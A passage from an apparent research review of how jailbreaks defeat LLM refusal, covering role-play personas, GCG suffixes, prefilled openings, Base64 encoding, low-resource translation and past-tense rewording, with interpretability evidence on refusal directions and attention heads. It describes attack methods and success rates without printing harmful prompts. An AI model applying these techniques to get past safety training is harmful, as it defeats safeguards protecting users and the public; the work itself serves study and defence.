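Role-play doesn't always work by producing a compliant opening. Bosco and Srinivasan report that persona attacks on Falcon-Mamba led to answers that began with a disclaimer and then complied.

They also tried to defend Mistral-7B against a persona attack that succeeded 97.0% of the time. While the model wrote, they strengthened a pattern in its activations associated with refusal, weakened one associated with the persona, or did both. The attack still succeeded 77.0% of the time when they strengthened refusal and 96.0% when they weakened the persona, but only 5.0% when they did both. This suggests that the persona does more than weaken refusal, since strengthening refusal should otherwise have been enough. However, they limited how much they strengthened refusal to keep the model's text coherent, so strengthening it further might have worked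 alone. They also made the changes throughout the answer, so the results don't show whether the persona mattered most at the start or later. On Llama-3.1-8B, the same attack succeeded only 1.0% of the time.

A transcript in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) gives a clearer example of a model that refused at first and then complied. The prompt specified a format, and the model wrote a fixed phrase, declined to help, repeated the phrase and then supplied a structured guide of about 3,600 characters. In another run, the model started in much the same way but repeated its refusal instead. The format probably gave the model separate places for the refusal and the guide, so it could write both and still follow the instructions. This is only one transcript, and it involves a dictated layout more than a character. But earlier results showed that a refusal opening normally protects even a base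 model strongly, and here an instruction in the prompt seems to have overridden that protection.

Changing a model's activations directly provides further evidence that a character affects the whole answer. In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li (2026) derived an activation pattern for a "compliant persona" by comparing activations under instructions to be compliant with those under the opposite instructions. Adding this pattern to Llama-3.1-8B reduced its refusal rate on 313 harmful requests from 97.4% to 1.6%, but only 42.2% of the outputs bypassed refusal, while the other 56.2% were incoherent or otherwise degraded. Patterns for other traits changed the tone of answers as expected, with hostile patterns making them more hostile and supportive ones making them more emotionally attuned.

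Zhong and Li argue that the persona acts late in the network, preventing a refusal from being expressed after earlier layers have determined that the model should refuse. They added the persona pattern at layer 20, and removing it at layer 22 brought refusals back to 85.9%. Removing a random pattern at layer 22 had no effect. Removing the persona pattern at layer 20 brought refusals back to 96.8%, but this is weaker evidence because it only undid the change they had made there.

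Zhong and Li's results show that persona-like states can change both refusal and tone, but not that role-play jailbreaks create those states. Their persona was defined by compliance, which makes it closer to an instruction not to refuse than to a fictional character. They also added the pattern directly, and a prompt may not produce a comparable change.

Framing can also affect what commercial models write and whether they answer. *DeflectBench* (2026) asked four models to write fallacious arguments about the same 80 claims under seven framings. When the prompt presented the task as coaching, no model refused more than 0.6% of the time. When it presented the task as manipulation, GPT-5.5 nearly always refused. Between 89.2% and 99.1% of the models' answers under the coaching framing also labelled the fallacy as one. But a coach who wants a fallacy explained is arguably making a different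 request from a propagandist who wants to use it, so the prompt may have changed the goal of the request as well as its framing.

### Does fiction make a request look legitimate?

A rival explanation is that role-play may make a harmful request look like acceptable work, such as research, training or a film script, so the model has little basis for refusing. The compliant opening would then result from how the model interpreted the request, rather than cause the harmful answer.

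Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Text*, separate a request's goal, meaning what the user wants, from its framing, meaning how the prompt presents it. They model the choice between complying and refusing as

Π = ω(F) · (r − b), with the model complying if Π > U

where r lists the rewards of carrying out the task, b lists the penalties, ω(F) gives the weights that the framing F puts on each consideration, and U is a learned threshold. A change of framing leaves r and b alone and alters the weights.

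Suppose a model weighs two considerations, helpfulness with a value of +2 and harm with a value of −4, and complies if the weighted total is above zero. If a plain request gives them weights of 0.3 and 0.7, the total is −2.2 and the model refuses. If a film script shifts the weights to 0.8 and 0.2, the total is +0.8 and the model complies, although the value for harm is still −4.

In this model, a framing that makes a request look legitimate in the strict sense would reduce the penalty b. If the weights stayed at 0.3 and 0.7 but the net value for harm rose from −4 to −0.5, the total would be +0.25 and the language model would again comply. We can't tell from its behaviour whether the framing raised the net value for harm or lowered its weight, because only their product affects the decision.

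Farzam and colleagues built pairs of prompts with the same goal but different framings, or the same framing but different goals. They used these pairs to train a small network that splits a model's activations into one part for the goal and one for the framing. The two signals were concentrated at different layers. This shows that information about the goal and the framing can be separated, but the model might not use it the way their formula describes. The formula also treats compliance as a single decision, so it doesn't predict whether the framing still matters after the opening.

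Chowdhury and colleagues measured something closer to the model's recognition of harm. They matched each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic and recorded how the model's activations differed between the two. With r now standing for that difference without role-play and δ for the difference within a role-play prompt, their score is

⟨δ, r⟩ / ‖r‖²

A score of one means that the role-play prompt left the original difference intact along its own direction, and zero means that none of it remained along that direction. For requests that the models refused when asked plainly but not under role-play, the score in the later layers was 0.75 to 0.80 at the words of the request. At the chat template tokens just before the answer, it was 0.09 to 0.14 for these requests and 0.26 to 0.30 for those the models still refused under role-play.

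This doesn't rule out the legitimacy reading, even though the model still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones while it read them. The score compares two requests inside the same role-play prompt, so anything the prompt adds equally to both cancels out. A scenario that made every request look like authorised work could leave the score unchanged. A transformer also reads from left to right, so the activations at the request can't reflect instructions that come after it. The template tokens are the first point where the activations can reflect the whole prompt. A low score there might mean that the model has classified the request as acceptable in context, or that it is about to produce a compliant opening for some other reason.

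Another experiment suggests that much of the scenario's effect arises before the model writes its first word. Chowdhury and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B a prompt with a scenario and closing instructions. At the template tokens only, they replaced the outputs of three attention heads (components that carry information between positions) with the outputs from the same prompt without the scenario. Harmful answers fell by 56.2 percentage points, even though the scenario stayed in the prompt while the model wrote. This is consistent with the scenario working through the opening words, but later tokens can also draw on the altered states, so the effect may extend beyond the opening. Copying the outputs the other way, from the prompt with the scenario into the one without it, increased harmful answers by only 20.5 points.

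They also tested whether these heads responded to the difference between acting out a scenario and analysing it. The results were inconclusive because swapping between wordings of the instruction to analyse also changed how often the model complied.

Running the fixed-opening comparison with and without the scenario could test the rival explanations. If the scenario works by making the request look legitimate, answers should be more harmful when it is present, because the model is less likely to stop or leave out details. The model should also be more likely to reverse a forced refusal opening and answer the request.

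Either result could also occur if the model were imitating the character's style. The experiment therefore needs to vary how respectable the character is, for instance by comparing a licensed professional with an openly malicious character while keeping the task and closing instructions the same. If role-play works by making a request seem legitimate, the professional should be more effective. This explanation fits the prompts that Chowdhury and colleagues wrote, all of which supply a plausible professional purpose. It fits AIM less well, because that prompt instructs the model to be immoral and still worked on 75% of requests to GPT-4, although a model might treat even a villain's answer as harmless fiction.

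## Do these attacks share an internal state behind the words?

A model processes the whole prompt, including any suffix, demonstrations or scenario, before it writes the first word of its answer. An attack might put the model into a compliant state at that stage, and "Sure, here is" would be only the first visible sign of that state. The state would then cause the harmful answer, although the opening would appear to cause it.

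The prefilling results show that the opening has an effect of its own, which rules out the extreme version of this view. Prefilled words come after the prompt, so they can't change the activations there. Yet a few of them were enough to get many harmful answers from Llama-2, which otherwise refused almost everything. We don't yet know whether attacks also create an internal state that makes harmful answers more likely once the opening is fixed. If they do, the exclusivity claim is false.

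### Cutting the path from the suffix

Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, looked for a shared internal state behind GCG attacks. They ran GCG on 300 requests against Gemma2-2B, a small Google model, and added suffixes from intermediate steps to get 1,200 in total. They tried each suffix on 741 harmful requests, for nearly 900,000 prompts in total. A classifier scored each answer from 0 to 1, with 0.65 or more counting as a success and 0.35 or less as a failure. Although GCG had tuned each suffix to a single request, most worked on more than 2% of all the requests, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%.

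Information can pass from one token to another in a transformer only through attention. In each layer, token j takes information from each earlier token i in proportion to a weight

Aⱼᵢ = exp(sⱼᵢ) / Σₖ exp(sⱼₖ)

where sⱼᵢ is a raw score that the model computes for the pair. Attention knockout sets chosen scores to minus infinity, which makes the corresponding weights exactly zero. Token j then gets nothing directly from token i, though the text of the prompt stays the same and all other connections still work.

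Ben-Tov and colleagues sampled 1,000 successful attacks and cut the suffix's connections to one later group of tokens at a time, in every layer. When they cut the connection to the chat template tokens just before the answer, nearly every attack failed and the model refused, even though the answer could still draw on the suffix directly. Cutting the suffix's connection to the opening words of the answer made attacks fail only occasionally.

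The model chooses its first word using the activations at the last template token, so the cut may simply have brought back "I cannot", an explanation that fits the exclusivity claim. To check this, Ben-Tov and colleagues repeated the cut while fixing how the answer began. When they forced the answer to start with spaces, punctuation, extra template tokens or a single compliant word such as "Sure", nearly all the attacks still failed. When they supplied a full affirmative opening, the cut still defeated more than 60% of the successful attacks for most suffixes.

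The opening was the same with and without the cut, so it can't explain those failures. Chance can't explain them either, because the model always wrote its most probable token. For most suffixes, fewer than 40% of the attacks still worked after the cut, and the ones that did presumably needed little more than the opening.

Cutting connections could damage an answer in ways unrelated to safety. That is unlikely to be the main explanation, because the template tokens could still receive information from the request and the rest of the prompt, much as they would without a suffix. But the published results for the prefilled condition don't separate refusals from answers that failed for other reasons.

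### The same opening with and without a suffix

A simpler experiment in the same paper needs no changes inside the model. Ben-Tov and colleagues prefilled an affirmative opening and added either a GCG suffix or a meaningless one, such as a row of exclamation marks. Many of the GCG suffixes made prefilling more successful. This is the fixed-opening comparison that was missing from the earlier work on suffixes, and it shows that for many suffixes

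P(harm | x, GCG suffix, o) > P(harm | x, meaningless suffix, o)

The exclusivity claim requires the two sides to be equal, so it is false for GCG on this model. GCG raises the continuation factor as well as the opening factor, like Attack B in the earlier example.

This is a little surprising, because GCG's objective rewards only the opening. One possible explanation is that suffixes that make "Sure, here is" very likely are easiest to find if they also weaken whatever normally produces a refusal, and that this effect lasts after the answer begins.

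Ben-Tov and colleagues ran their main knockout experiments only on Gemma2-2B, so the size of the effect may be specific to that model. Zhu and colleagues had found that Gemma-2 often starts with the standard phrase and then gives a useless answer, so a suffix can add a lot to the effect of a compliant opening. It could add less on a model that usually continues harmfully after the same opening.

### Restoring a failed attack

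Activation patching is the reverse of knockout. The experimenter records part of the model's internal computation in one run and inserts it into another. If the second run then behaves like the first, the inserted part was enough to change the behaviour.

Ben-Tov and colleagues matched 300 failed attacks with successful attacks on the same requests. They kept each failed prompt's text, including its suffix, and replaced only the outputs of the attention layers at the template tokens with those from the successful run. Most of the failed attacks then succeeded. Extending the replacement into the answer helped slightly more, and most of that extra gain came from the answer's first few tokens.

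They call the attack shallow because the GCG suffix has most of its effect just before the answer starts and doesn't need to keep influencing the model as it writes. This result supports Qi and colleagues' account of where safety training is weak.

This is compatible with the exclusivity claim being false. The activations are altered early, at the template tokens, and every later token can draw on them, so the opening words don't account for the whole effect.

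Patching alone could not have shown this. The patched model generated its own opening, so the restored attacks may have worked partly or wholly through those words. Patching also copied everything attention had brought to the template tokens, including any information from the request itself. Forcing a refusal opening onto attacks that normally succeed would also help show whether the state can override that opening.

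The state before the answer also doesn't fully determine the outcome. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) sampled ten answers to each of 10,329 jailbreak prompts from each of 20 open-weight models. For nearly one prompt in five, the scores of the ten answers covered the whole range from 0 to 1, even though the model had the same prompt, and therefore the same activations before the answer, each time. Some of the variation may be noise from the judge model, but a swing from 0 to 1 is too large for that to be a good general explanation. The words the model happened to sample must often have changed the outcome, though the scores don't show whether the answers diverged in the opening or later.

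### What the suffix does to the template tokens

To see how the suffix changes the template tokens, Ben-Tov and colleagues measured how much each part of the prompt contributes to the last one. Attention's output at that token is a sum of vectors, one from each earlier part of the prompt. If Y is the total and Y_T is the contribution from part T, then the dominance of T is

D_T = ⟨Y_T, Y⟩ / ‖Y‖²

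where the brackets denote the dot product. The dominance scores of all the parts add up to one. Suppose that the total is (4, 0), the suffix contributes (3, 1) and everything else contributes (1, −1). The suffix then has a dominance of 12/16, or 0.75, and the rest has 0.25.

In one example, a GCG suffix followed a request about bombs. The request's contribution began to fade after the seventh layer, and the suffix dominated after the fifteenth. With a meaningless suffix, the model refused and the suffix did not become dominant like this. Ben-Tov and colleagues call the takeover "hijacking". It suggests that GCG works partly by displacing the request's influence at the point where the model is about to answer.

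They also compared GCG with handwritten suffixes on 30 harmful requests. Some handwritten suffixes required the model to begin affirmatively and cooperate, like the dictated openings in role-play prompts. Others required a harmless greeting, gave formatting instructions or stated an irrelevant fact. Averaged over the upper half of the layers, the dominance of GCG suffixes was more than 1.5 times that of the other kinds, including the handwritten jailbreaks.

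An instruction to begin with "Sure" and a GCG suffix are both meant to produce the same opening words, but they have measurably different effects inside the model. The difference may be one of degree, since the handwritten jailbreaks also had a strong effect by this measure. The comparison also doesn't show which attack depends more on the opening. Testing that would require repeating the knockout and prefilling experiments with the handwritten prompts.

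Suffixes with more dominance tended to work on more requests. The rank correlation was 0.55 across 350 suffixes on Gemma2-2B (at the twentieth layer) and 0.62 across 100 suffixes on Qwen2.5-1.5B (at the twenty-first), where 1 would be perfect agreement. The relationship remained when Ben-Tov and colleagues looked only at prompts that the models had refused, so high dominance isn't just a by-product of compliance. But the correlations are moderate, and some other property of the strongest suffixes could have produced both their dominance and their success.

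An intervention gives better evidence. Ben-Tov and colleagues ranked the contributions from the user's message to the template tokens by attention weight, and reduced the top 1% to a tenth of their size. They chose sets of prompts so that 60% of the attacks succeeded before this change. Success then fell to 9.3% on Gemma2-2B, 16.3% on Qwen2.5-1.5B and 23.7% on Llama-3.1-8B, while scores on harmless tasks fell by at most about two percentage points. Strong attention to the user's message therefore seems to be part of how these attacks work on all three models. The test didn't hold the opening of the answer constant, so it doesn't show how much of the effect came through the first words.

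### The refusal direction

If different jailbreaks share a state, the obvious candidate is the absence of whatever makes a model refuse. Researchers often represent this as a direction in the space of activations. A common way to find such a direction is to subtract one average from another:

r = mean activation on harmful requests − mean activation on harmless requests

An experimenter can then remove the direction from any activation h:

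h′ = h − (h · r̂) r̂

where r̂ is r scaled to length one. This leaves every other component of the activation unchanged. For example, if h is (3, 4) and r̂ is (1, 0), then h′ is (0, 4).

Angell and colleagues summarise the best-known result, by Arditi and colleagues (2024). In several open-weight models, removing a single direction restored abilities that safety training was meant to suppress, and adding it made the models refuse even harmless requests. Because Arditi and colleagues intervened on the direction, their result is causal evidence that the direction controls refusal. We can't tell from this whether a particular jailbreak works by reducing the direction, or how much of the intervention's effect comes through the opening, because the intervention changes the opening along with everything else.

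Ben-Tov and colleagues note that several earlier studies found that jailbreaks move the activations at the last template token away from directions associated with harmfulness. Their own result suggests how a suffix might do this. If the harmful request contributes very little at that token, less is present there to trigger a refusal.

The problem with interpreting the many-shot activations applies to these measurements too, because the model computes the probabilities of its first word directly from the final activation h at the last template token:

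p(first word | prompt) = softmax(W h)

where W is a fixed matrix and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities. An attack that replaces "I cannot" with "Sure" or "Here" must therefore change h. Two attacks that had nothing else in common would still both appear to move away from refusal at this token. Finding that jailbroken prompts look alike there may be little more than another way of observing that their answers begin alike.

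Researchers looking for a shared internal state can easily mistake correlation for cause. Intervening on the activations shows that they affect the answer, but researchers must also hold the opening fixed to learn whether the activations drive the whole answer or only the choice of first word. Ben-Tov and colleagues did both, so their experiments are unusually informative.

### Recognising harm without refusing

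A direction calculated from harmful and harmless requests may also mix two signals, one for the model's recognition that a request is harmful and one for its tendency to refuse. The two usually occur together, but a jailbreak could separate them.

*Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026; a different group from the one behind *Jailbroken*) looks for this separation in models that accept both text and images. The researchers kept the harmful request in plain text and added an image. Even a blank image, which contains no demonstration, character or instruction about how to begin the answer, raised the jailbreak rate of LLaVA-1.5-7B by 28.13% on one dataset.

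They recorded the activations at the last token of the prompt and found the two directions along which these varied most. The first separated harmless inputs from harmful ones, and the second separated harmful inputs the model refused from those it answered. In the middle and later layers, a simple linear classifier could distinguish all three groups almost perfectly.

Wei, Li and colleagues conclude that the model recognises the harm but fails to refuse. They contrast this with an older explanation, that adding an image stops the model from noticing the harm at all. They also cite Zhou and colleagues (2024), who found that jailbreaks can break the link between recognising harm and refusing in text-only models. The role-play results from Chowdhury and colleagues are similar in one respect, since the models still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones as they read them.

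The harmless examples came from a general instruction dataset and the harmful ones from safety benchmarks. The strongest direction might therefore partly reflect differences in style or images, which weakens the evidence for recognition.

Wei, Li and colleagues also report that many jailbroken answers contained safety warnings. The reported frequency is probably too high, because they detected warnings by searching for phrases such as "please note that" and "it is essential to". In one answer they print, "it is essential to" introduces advice on avoiding detection. The same answer does end with a genuine warning that the activity is illegal, so the finding has some support.

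The evidence about refusal is better. Wei, Li and colleagues defined a jailbreak direction as

d = (μ_jailbreak − μ_refusal) / ‖μ_jailbreak − μ_refusal‖

where the two means are average activations on harmful inputs that the model answered and refused. They then measured how far adding an image moved each input along d. The movement was larger for jailbreaks than for refusals, and close to zero for harmless inputs. When they obscured the images with different amounts of noise, clearer images produced both larger movements and more jailbreaks. That is still a correlation, because the image could have caused both separately.

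They therefore changed the activations directly. When they subtracted the movement along d just before the first word, the attack success rate on LLaVA fell from 84.9% to 12.4% on one dataset. Pushing refused inputs along d turned between 67.7% and 80.1% of them into jailbreaks. The direction influences whether this model refuses. But removing it also changes the state from which the model chooses its first word, so we would expect the same result if the direction worked only through the opening.

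### Do different attacks move activations the same way?

Attacks within one family can shift a model's internal state in very similar directions. Wei, Li and colleagues calculated the jailbreak direction separately for nine sets of inputs, from three datasets with three kinds of image each. On LLaVA, every pair of directions had a cosine similarity above 0.7, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relationship. But all nine directions came from adding images to harmful text, so the result is weak evidence about suffixes or role-play.

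Removing movement along the same direction also weakened image attacks that were not used to calculate it. One of these optimises the image to trigger an affirmative response, much as GCG optimises a suffix. The removal cut its success on LLaVA from 76.1% to 11.3%. It cut the success of another attack, which shuffles the text and image instructions, from 85.2% to 14.9%. Both attacks thus depended on movement along this direction, despite their different methods. However, both used requests from the dataset used to calculate the direction.

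The post *jailbreak steering generalization* makes a broader comparison, using Vicuna, Qwen1.5 and MPT chat models. It averages the difference in activations between the same requests with and without a jailbreak, which gives a vector for each type of jailbreak, including personas, fictional settings, changes of style and GCG suffixes. Steering the model with a vector from one group of jailbreaks helped prevent jailbreaks from other groups.

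This evidence of overlap comes from an intervention, so it is stronger than a resemblance between activations. But the overlap might be very general. Each vector includes the difference between a prompt the model is about to refuse and one it is about to answer. Reversing that difference would make refusal more likely for any attack, even if the attacks had suppressed refusal in unrelated ways. The vectors also clustered by type, with persona prompts resembling other persona prompts, so the attacks did not all have the same effect.

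The next table sets these findings beside the earlier ones.

| Attack | Change near the end of the prompt | Evidence from intervention |
|---|---|---|
| GCG suffix | The suffix dominates and the request contributes little | Cutting, copying or suppressing the suffix's influence changes the outcome |
| Many-shot priming | Activations move towards those of harmless requests | None in the study described earlier |
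| Role-play | The difference between harmful and harmless requests mostly disappears | Swapping the outputs of three attention heads changes the outcome |
| Added image | Activations leave the refused group but stay separate from harmless inputs | Removing or adding the movement changes the outcome |

All four attacks change the model's internal state at the end of the prompt, and the change is associated with less refusal, but it isn't clear that they lead to the same state. After many harmful demonstrations, the model's state for a harmful request came to resemble its state for a harmless one, whereas the states for jailbreaks with images formed a separate group. These studies used different models and measurements, which may explain part of the difference. A fair comparison would apply all four attacks to the same requests on one model, then repeat the interventions with the opening of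 the answer held fixed.

I think the attacks most likely share a final step, weakening refusal just before the answer, but reach it in different ways. Some also change how the model interprets the request or what kind of answer it writes. Only GCG has been tested in a way that separates the internal state from the affirmative opening, so for the other attack families this remains a guess.

### Why some jailbreaks work on many models

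If jailbreaks exploit a common state, we might expect prompts that work on one model to work on others with similar internal representations. Angell and colleagues tested this on 20 Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 500 million to 70 billion parameters. They applied 33 jailbreak methods to 313 requests, and defined a prompt's strength on a model as its average score over ten answers.

To compare two models, they recorded how each represented 10,000 harmless prompts. For every prompt they found its 100 nearest neighbours in each model. The similarity of the models is then

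similarity = |G₁ ∩ G₂| / |G₁ ∪ G₂|

where G₁ and G₂ are the sets of neighbour pairs in the two models. If each model had 100 such pairs and they shared 50, there would be 150 different pairs in total, and the similarity would be one third. Using harmless prompts keeps the measure from simply recording whether two models refuse the same things.

Among the pairs of models with the most similar representations, a jailbreak's strength on one model was always a good predictor of its success on the other. Some dissimilar pairs also showed strong transfer, so similar representations seem helpful but not necessary.

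In the 2026 version of the study, *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, Angell and colleagues also report that persona prompts transferred far more often than ciphers, which encode the request. They suggest that prompts in natural language exploit representations that models share, while ciphers rely on quirks of particular models. A simpler explanation for at least part of the gap is that some of the models may be unable to read the cipher, which would not be evidence about how they refuse requests. Even if personas transfer well, that shows only that they affect different models in similar ways, not that personas and suffixes affect one model in the same way.

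To get beyond correlation, Angell and colleagues trained one model, the student, to imitate another model's answers to harmless requests. They did this for three pairs from different families, and in one pair the similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42. Prompts that were strong against the student then succeeded more often against the model it had imitated.

In the test on the fixed set of 10,329 prompts, neither the prompts nor the imitated model changed, so no prompt became more effective against that model. Training changed which prompts counted as strong against the student, and the student became a better guide to the imitated model's weaknesses. Training did help produce more effective attacks in a separate test, where new suffixes optimised on the trained students worked better against the imitated models than suffixes optimised on the original students.

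The 2025 version says that the greater similarity "causally improves" transfer. The abstract of the 2026 version says that increasing similarity through this training "systematically increases" transfer. That is closer to what the experiment can show, because imitation changes more than internal representations. The student also learns the other model's style, including the words that usually begin its helpful answers. A suffix that gets the student to produce those words might then get the other model to produce them too.

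*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) gives a further reason for caution. Its proof starts with two networks that produce the same output for every input but represent the input differently. Suppose one network stores a refusal signal in its first internal number and the topic in its second, while the other network does the reverse. Any prompt that defeats the first network will also defeat the second, but setting the first internal number to zero will stop refusals in the first network and erase the topic in the second. The paper reports the same contrast in real language models, where attacks on internal representations succeeded against the models they were built for but did not transfer.

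A prompt can therefore transfer because two models behave alike, even if their internal states have little in common. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language* (2025) reviews some of the competing explanations of transfer from work on image classifiers, including shared features, similar gradients and model complexity. Two chatbots trained on similar example answers may also comply in much the same words. Angell and colleagues didn't hold those words fixed, so their results can't show whether transfer comes from a shared internal state or from a shared way of starting an answer.

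## Which jailbreaks do the first words fail to explain?

Suffixes, demonstrations and role-play all have to get past a refusal the model would normally give. An attacker can instead avoid that refusal by disguising a request so that the model has little reason to refuse, or by dividing a harmful task among several requests that look harmless. A model can also begin with a refusal and then write the harmful content.

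### Requests that refusal training doesn't reach

Wei and colleagues explained role-play by competing objectives, and they call their other explanation for jailbreaks mismatched generalisation. A model learns to read and write from a wide range of text, but its refusal training covers a much narrower set of requests. The model can therefore interpret some requests that its refusal training doesn't cover, and it answers them much as it would answer anything else. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) adds that safety training tends to overfit to the patterns in its limited data.

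An attack of this kind raises the opening factor, since the model now starts to answer. But the affirmative opening results from how the model interprets the request, so the attack doesn't have to target the opening directly. We also expect the continuation factor to rise, because if the model doesn't recognize a request as harmful, nothing should make it stop halfway through the answer. Prefilling the same opening on the plain and disguised versions of a request would test this expectation, but none of the studies of disguised requests described here did that.

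### Encoded requests

Wei and colleagues' main example is Base64, a standard way of writing any data as letters, digits and a few symbols. They tried it on the same 32 harmful requests they used for role-play, encoding the request, the answer or both.

| Attack | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 0% |
| Encoded answer only | 6% | 3% |
| Encoded request only | 9% | 0% |
| Encoded request and answer | 34% | 38% |

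GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker model, gave harmful answers to only 3% of requests when both the requests and the answers were encoded in Base64. Another 91% of its answers were unclear, apparently because it couldn't read the encoding. The attack works only on fairly capable models, so making models more capable can create new weaknesses if refusal training doesn't keep up.

The table supports the idea of a misread request less than it first appears to. If the model simply failed to recognise harm in Base64, encoding the request alone should have been enough, but only encoding both the request and the answer clearly worked. Wei and colleagues conclude that encoding the request matters more than encoding the answer. On GPT-4, however, encoding only the request worked for three requests and encoding only the answer worked for two, while on Claude the counts were none and one.

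Asking for an encoded answer may help a jailbreak for the same reason that dictating the opening does, since an answer in Base64 can't begin with the usual tokens of "I cannot". The model could encode a refusal, but its training probably contained few examples of one. The Base64 attack therefore seems to work partly by disguising the request and partly by removing the normal refusal opening.

Another of their results suggests that these are separate weaknesses. When Wei and colleagues added a dictated opening and a ban on refusal phrases to the Base64 attack, it succeeded on 66% of requests to Claude, or 21 of the 32. Used separately, the Base64 attack succeeded on 12, the dictated opening on none and the ban on five. Even if those 17 successes were all on different requests, the combination succeeded on at least four requests where every separate method had failed. *Generalization Limits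 of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* similarly predicts that a model's safety training can fail against a combination of attacks that the model resists individually.

### Less common languages

Translating a request into another language exploits the same gap, since models learn many languages but may be trained on few refusals in some of them. *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (2025) reviews earlier studies in which models gave more unsafe answers in languages with less training text. One of these, by Deng and colleagues (2024), covered 30 languages and found that fine-tuning reduced unsafe answers.

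Translation alone now looks like a weak attack, as the rubric scores from Nguyen and colleagues showed. In *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages*, Marx and Dunaiski (2026) also found that translating a single request into Afrikaans, Kiswahili, isiXhosa or isiZulu was ineffective against the commercial models they tested.

A shortage of training text can weaken the attack as well as the defence, because a model that reads a language poorly may misunderstand the request or give a useless answer. Marx and Dunaiski think poor translation limited their automated attacks. When people carried out the attacks, the success rate rose by 20.0 percentage points in Afrikaans, 12.7 in isiZulu and 12.3 in isiXhosa, but by only about one point in Kiswahili. People can also adapt to the model's replies, so better translation may not explain the whole improvement.

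### Questions about the past

A much smaller change than translating a request can be enough to jailbreak a model. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) had GPT-3.5 Turbo reword 100 harmful requests as questions about how people did such things in the past. They allowed up to 20 rewordings of each request, then repeated the experiment with questions about the future. GPT-4 judged the answers.

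| Model | Direct request | Past tense | Future tense |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1% | 88% | 61% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 53% | 5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 74% | 25% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0% | 74% | 59% |
| Llama-3 8B | 0% | 27% | 11% |

Allowing 20 attempts inflates the attack's advantage over a direct request, but a single past-tense rewording still succeeded on 57% of requests to GPT-4o. The choice of judge matters more. With Llama-3 70B as the judge, the same attack succeeded on 65% of requests to GPT-4o and 25% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

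The future-tense results help separate the effect of tense from that of rewording. The past-tense and future-tense versions both turn commands into questions, and on GPT-4o and Gemma-2 the future tense produced most of the increase. On Claude, it had almost no effect, so the past tense itself must have mattered. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that safety training may contain more harmful requests about future or hypothetical events than about past ones, or that models treat history as more innocent.

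The attack worked best on hacking, fraud and economic harm. It did worse on harassment, disinformation and sexual content, where Andriushchenko and Flammarion think the requests contain more conspicuous words. This fits the idea that the model is deciding whether it should refuse. If the attack only forced a compliant opening, its success should depend less on how obvious the harm was, though conspicuous words could also make that opening harder to produce.

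Andriushchenko and Flammarion then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense rewordings of half the requests, each followed by the same short refusal. They mixed these with ordinary conversations and tested the model on the other half of the requests. When refusals made up 5% of the training data, the attack's success rate fell from 74% to zero. The model also refused 22% of borderline but harmless requests, up from 3%.

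The new training examples contained only ordinary refusals, and none in which the model started to comply and then recovered, yet the attack stopped working. The original training had evidently not taught GPT-3.5 Turbo which requests to refuse, and adding examples of those requests was enough to correct this.

Past-tense questions also worked on a model that had learned to resist suffixes tuned on another model. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tried GCG suffixes optimised on Vicuna in the same evaluation. With Llama-3 70B as the judge, suffixes and past-tense questions each succeeded on 47% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo. On GPT-4o, the suffixes succeeded on only 1%, while past-tense questions succeeded on 65%. Developers can therefore close off one attack and leave the other open, but these results don't show that the attacks work differently, because the transferred suffixes may never have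 got GPT-4o to start complying.

Putting a request in the past tense may also change its meaning. The judge compared the answer with the original request, but a general account might be a reasonable answer to a question about history. The attack has clearly succeeded if the answer gives current, usable instructions, whereas if it describes what people once did, the result depends on how much detail the judge requires.

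### Attention heads that respond to tense

Park, Park and Kang (2025), in *ASGUARD*, looked inside four open-weight models for the parts responsible for the past-tense attack. They traced how information flowed between components during an answer, scoring each connection from component u to component v as

score(u → v) = (zᵤ − z′ᵤ) · average of ∂L/∂(input of v)

Here zᵤ and z′ᵤ are the outputs of u on the past-tense and present-tense prompts, and L measures the difference in what the model predicts. The average is over points between the two runs. A high score means that u's output changed a lot between the prompts and that v was sensitive to the change.

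They did this for requests that the model refused in the present tense but answered in the past tense, and for requests it refused in both tenses. They then picked out the attention heads that appeared only in the connections behind successful attacks. To check whether these heads mattered, they set the heads' outputs to zero and repeated the attack.

| Model | Heads found | Attack success | With those heads silenced |
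|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11 | 42% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7 | 51% | 41% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 9 | 38% | 34% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 10 | 28% | 22% |

Silencing the same number of random heads reduced success by only one or two points, so the selected heads do play some part in the jailbreak. But silencing the selected heads still left most of the attack's success intact on every model.

It isn't clear that all of the selected heads respond to tense. For successful attacks, Park and colleagues paired the past-tense prompt with a harmful answer and the present-tense prompt with a refusal. For failed attacks, they paired both prompts with refusals. The heads could therefore be related to giving a harmful answer rather than to tense. A simple classifier using the activations of one Llama head distinguished past from present tense correctly 76.6% of the time, but classifiers for some other heads did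 no better than chance.

Park and colleagues also learned a set of multipliers for the outputs of the selected heads, choosing values that made the model refuse. This cut the attack's success rate on Llama from 42% to 13%. This result is weaker evidence about where the vulnerability lies, because the multipliers could have introduced a new tendency to refuse. Multipliers for ten random heads cut the success rate to 25%, and both sets of multipliers made the model refuse harmless requests more often.

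The most useful evidence on whether jailbreaks share a mechanism comes from Park and colleagues' comparison of three attacks on Llama-3.1-8B. They linked 11 attention heads to the tense attack and four to GCG suffixes, with only one head in common. That head was poor at distinguishing past from present, so it may have a more general role. The two heads linked to LogiBreak, an attack that rewrites requests as formal logic, were not linked to either of the other attacks. The three attacks seem to act through mostly different heads, but they could still weaken refusal in the same way just before the answer.

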